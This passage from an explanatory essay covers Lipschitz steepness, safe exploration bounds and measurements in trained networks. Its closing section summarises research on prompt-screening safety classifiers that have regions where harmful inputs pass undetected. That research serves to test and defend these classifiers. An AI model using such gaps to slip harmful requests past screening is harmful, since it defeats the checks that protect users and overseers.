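Liaw and Plaut prove two impossibility results. The first concerns distributions in which very unfamiliar situations are so common that the average distance from the origin is infinite. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − Ld, where d is that distance. An agent that always commits on the first step then has an infinite expected loss from that step alone. The result also holds if the agent commits with some fixed probability or waits a fixed number of steps first. Most standard algorithms begin by trying every action, so the result applies to them.

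In the second result, every situation lies at distance T from the origin. The reward for committing is 1 everywhere in one world and 1 − LT at that distance in the other, and the agent can't tell the worlds apart without committing. Committing once adds LT − 1 to its regret in the bad world, while never committing adds 1 per step in the good one. With L = 1 and a million steps, any algorithm therefore has an expected regret of about half a million or more in at least one of the two worlds. Because the agent can't explore safely here, its regret bound is also proportional to T.

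#### Simulations and what counts as a catastrophe

The simulations were also run in one dimension, for up to 500,000 steps, with each run repeated ten times. Situations were drawn from either a normal distribution with a variance of 5 or a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. The reward for committing was either 1 everywhere or 1 minus the distance from the origin. The cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations. A standard algorithm that explores without regard to distance did well in three, but failed badly when situations came from the Cauchy distribution and the reward fell with distance.

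The size of the most extreme draws explains this failure. Among 500,000 draws from that Cauchy distribution, the most extreme typically lies about 460,000 from the origin, and committing there once loses almost as much as half a million good steps could earn. The cautious agent never takes that risk because its trusted region has a radius of only 13. It abstains on about 5% of situations because they are too unfamiliar, so it forgoes about 24,000 in the world where committing is always right.

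The agent still makes many losing decisions inside the trusted region. If each commitment loses 5, the agent may need about 17 commitments in a cube to establish that the mean is negative, and there are about 80 cubes per unit of distance. SafeOpt, by contrast, avoids every point below its threshold as long as its assumptions hold. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed T, since over a long enough run the agent can make up for any single loss, which is not true of a patient's death.

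The algorithm needs to know L, and Liaw and Plaut list adapting to an unknown L as future work. In their simulations, a somewhat different value of L would hardly have changed the agent's behaviour, because the radius of the trusted region doesn't depend on L and the cubes are only about 0.013 wide. If the true L were ten times higher, the agent would explore the same region and could lose ten times as much on each mistake. If the reward drops suddenly, as it does for a robot at the edge of a cliff, L is infinite and the trusted region no longer limits the loss.

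## Measurements of steepness in trained networks

The growth rates calculated so far are for an ideal learner that updates by Bayes' rule. A neural network has no explicit posterior. It is trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss, a measure of how badly its predictions fit the training examples. Whether these predictions sharpen in the same way is mostly an empirical question, and there is little evidence. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes how the Lipschitz constant changes during training as an open problem. Most measurements come from image classifiers, and none of the studies below measures a catastrophe probability.

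### A model that sharpens without new data

Theory gives a precise answer for logistic regression, one of the simplest models that gradient descent can train. Suppose engineers have driven test robots to many points along a cliff path and recorded which ones fell. The model predicts the risk at x as

p(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−v(x − c)))

where c is the estimated edge and v is a weight. The curve is steepest at c, where its slope is v/4, so L = v/4.

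If every safe example lies short of every fatal one, the data are separable. With c between the two groups, a larger v always brings every prediction closer to the truth, so no finite v is best and training never stops raising it. The rise slows down because the loss has less and less left to lose. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that the weights grow like the logarithm of the number of training steps, t. If c stays halfway between the last safe example and the first fatal one, which are G metres apart, their theorem gives

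L ≈ ln t / (2G)

plus a remainder that stays bounded. For a gap of 20 centimetres, and leaving out the remainder, L is about 17 per metre after a thousand steps and 35 after a million.

This is slower than any of the Bayesian rates, but it requires no new data. A Bayesian robot with a uniform prior and the same examples would spread its belief evenly over the gap, so L would stay at 5 per metre however long it computed. At a point 5 centimetres short of the middle of the gap, that robot estimates the risk at 25%. After a million steps, logistic regression puts it at 0.1%, though nothing in the data supports the lower figure.

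New examples also steepen the curve because they narrow the gap G. With exact answers at random points, the average of 1/G grows in proportion to the number of examples. After a fixed and very large number of steps t, L therefore grows at the Bayesian rate multiplied by (ln t)/2. If the wheels slip on gravel and some robots fall where others stop safely, the two groups overlap, so a finite v fits best and the growth stops.

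Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the size of the last layer's weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the network made its remaining mistakes with more confidence.

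### Estimating the steepness of a network

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so researchers calculate lower and upper bounds instead. The lower bound is the largest slope found across many inputs. The upper bound is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a difference between its inputs. This product is usually too high because a single small change can rarely be stretched by the maximum factor at every layer, and the overestimate compounds with depth.

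Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, calculated lower and upper estimates of the maximum slope. For a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs, the lower estimate was 136 and the upper one 389, while a search over a million points found a maximum slope of 144. For ResNet50, a deep image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection, the two estimates differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. A safety guarantee needs an upper estimate, even though the lower one is probably much closer to the true value.

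These figures are for a classifier's raw scores, one for each possible answer, which a function called softmax then turns into probabilities. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the probabilities change at most half as fast as the scores. The reduction is much greater where a prediction is confident. With two outcomes, the slope of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the score, or about a quarter of the score's slope at a risk of 50% and a hundredth at a risk of 1%. Khromov and Singh found that applying softmax greatly reduced the estimated Lipschitz constant. Growth in the steepness of raw scores is therefore not a reliable measure of growth in the steepness of a predicted risk.

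### Steepness during training

Khromov and Singh trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a small dataset in which each digit is a sequence of 40 numbers. Over the whole of training, the lower estimate grew 63-fold for a network with 256 hidden units and 40-fold for one with 65,536. The upper estimate grew 66-fold for the smaller network and 10-fold for the larger one.

The growth was not simply logarithmic. In one run, the lower estimate of steepness was 1.3 after 1,000 epochs, 9.9 after 10,000 and 19.4 after 50,000. It rose by 8.6 in the first interval and 9.5 in the second, whereas logarithmic growth would have made the second rise about 30% smaller than the first. The steepness appeared to level off eventually. It also grew under a squared-error loss, which, unlike the loss in logistic regression, does not reward ever larger scores.

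When the 256-unit network was trained on random subsets of the data, the lower estimate of its steepness grew roughly as the number of examples to the power 0.37, and the upper estimate to the power 0.53. Ten times as many examples made the lower estimate about 2.3 times as large. The same increase would make an ideal learner's L 3.2 times as large with noisy readings and ten times as large with exact answers at random points.

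### Larger networks and wrong labels

Experiments with networks of different sizes show that more accurate networks do not tend to be steeper, so steepness does not come only from knowledge. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, trained convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers of increasing size, mostly on CIFAR-10 and with up to 20% of the labels deliberately wrong. They measured the root mean square of the slopes at the training images, which is an average rather than a maximum.

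This average rose with network size until the network was just large enough to fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and then fell. The error on new images peaked at about the same size and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Khromov and Singh found the same rise and fall in their lower and upper estimates for convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

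In networks near the peak, the average slope kept rising throughout training, while much larger networks fitted all the labels quickly and their slopes hardly grew after that. The largest networks were therefore less steep than those at the peak, and they also made fewer errors. This is compatible with the earlier proof that confident predictions force L up, because the proof applies only to nearby points with opposite predictions, and images with different labels may be far apart.

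Khromov and Singh also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with anywhere from none to all of the labels shuffled. The networks got steeper as the share of shuffled labels increased, until they could no longer memorise the labels, and then became smoother. A Bayesian learner that allows for wrong labels would become less certain as the share of wrong labels increased. On the cliff path, a network that memorised a false report of a fall at 9 metres, where the ground is solid, might predict a narrow spike of risk there. The spike would raise L just as a real edge would.

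The training algorithm also affects steepness. Khromov and Singh got far steeper networks from Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, than from plain gradient descent on the same data.

### Steepness that held-out data support

Held-out examples can show whether a network's confidence is justified, at least on average. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) uses them to set a limit on L during training. After each epoch, it finds the temperature, which is the number it would have to divide the raw scores by to calibrate the predictions on held-out images. It then divides the limit by the temperature, which tightens the limit if the network is overconfident and loosens it if the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, limits that started between 0.01 and 10 settled within a range of 3%.

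They repeated this with fewer training images. The table's third column, which is not from their paper, shows what the limit would be if it grew exactly as the square root of the number of images, starting from their first value.

| Training images | Limit that gives calibrated predictions | Square-root growth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 52.5% |
| 5,000 | 12.9 | 11.6 | 71.7% |
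| 10,000 | 15.7 | 16.4 | 77.4% |
| 25,000 | 27.1 | 26.0 | 83.7% |
| 50,000 | 34.7 | 36.8 | 86.9% |

Of these measurements, this one is closest to the growth expected of a Bayesian learner, since confidence stayed within about three percentage points of accuracy while both increased. The match with the square root may be a coincidence, because that rate came from noisy readings of a single edge, and photographs in ten classes have no single edge. The table covers one dataset and one architecture, and Chiron and colleagues attribute the lower limits to simpler tasks. Calibration to within three points also doesn't show whether a predicted risk of one in a million is correct.

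### What a fixed limit costs

A designer could instead fix L in advance, so that a bound that depends on L doesn't weaken. Chiron and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 as well. In the table, the third column is average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points. The last column is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which there is proof that no change of length up to 0.14 could alter its answer. The proof uses the fact that if the top score leads the next by M, only a change of length at least M/(√2·L) can overturn it.

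| Limit on L | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Correct with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | −23.0 | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | −13.5 | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | −3.2 | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | +1.5 | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | +5.5 | 0.8% |
| None | 93.0% | +4.7 | – |

(The network without a limit had a somewhat different architecture, which may account for part of its lead.)

The tightest limit reduced accuracy by 30 percentage points and made the network badly underconfident. Chiron and colleagues explain that a network with a low limit cannot reproduce a sharp transition in the true probabilities, so it smooths the transition out. Dividing all of a trained network's scores by a constant would also lower L without changing the top-ranked answer, but it would flatten the probabilities in the same way.

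Larger networks lose less accuracy when their steepness is limited. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained networks with up to two billion parameters on ImageNet, with steepness limited to 1. The best network reached 57.0% accuracy, and 41.2% of the images had proofs covering changes up to the same length of 0.14. When the training aimed for proofs that hold up to a length of 1, accuracy was 41.0% and 22.4% of the images had proofs. On a subset of 400 classes, making the network four times as wide raised accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and the share of images with proofs from 22.9% to 30.0%.

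Some steepness also seems unnecessary. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compared two small CIFAR-10 networks that both reached about 45% accuracy. The upper estimate of steepness was 7,619 for one network and 15.2 for the other, which was trained with limits on its weights. The second network was also harder to fool with deliberately altered images.

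### Language models and safety classifiers

Newhouse and colleagues also limited L in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with 145 million parameters. With an upper bound of 10 on L, it predicted the next token (a word or part of one) correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. They matched the ordinary model only by letting the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. The largest signal inside that network on a test batch was only 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, so its real steepness is probably far below the bound. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of compressed language models, also calls the product over layers very loose and replaces it with a practical estimate that is not strictly a Lipschitz constant.

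Distance is also hard to define for text. Changing one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one, and two requests with no words in common can mean the same thing. Kezins (2026) argues in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that small neighbourhoods around an input, the usual basis for guarantees, therefore mean little for classifiers that screen prompts for harm. He instead drew boxes around known harmful prompts in the classifiers' internal representations and searched the boxes for points the classifiers would let through. For all three classifiers he trained, every arrangement of boxes contained such points. But a point in a box may not correspond to any prompt someone could write, so the result doesn't show how often the classifiers would fail in use.

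*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) considers the quantity closest to a catastrophe probability, the rate at which a language model gives unsafe answers. The paper assumes that this rate has a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the model's weights rather than its inputs. If the model samples its words according to their probabilities, the rate changes smoothly with those probabilities, but if it always picks the most probable word, a tiny change in the weights can switch the answer from safe to unsafe. The paper does not estimate the constant experimentally in either case.
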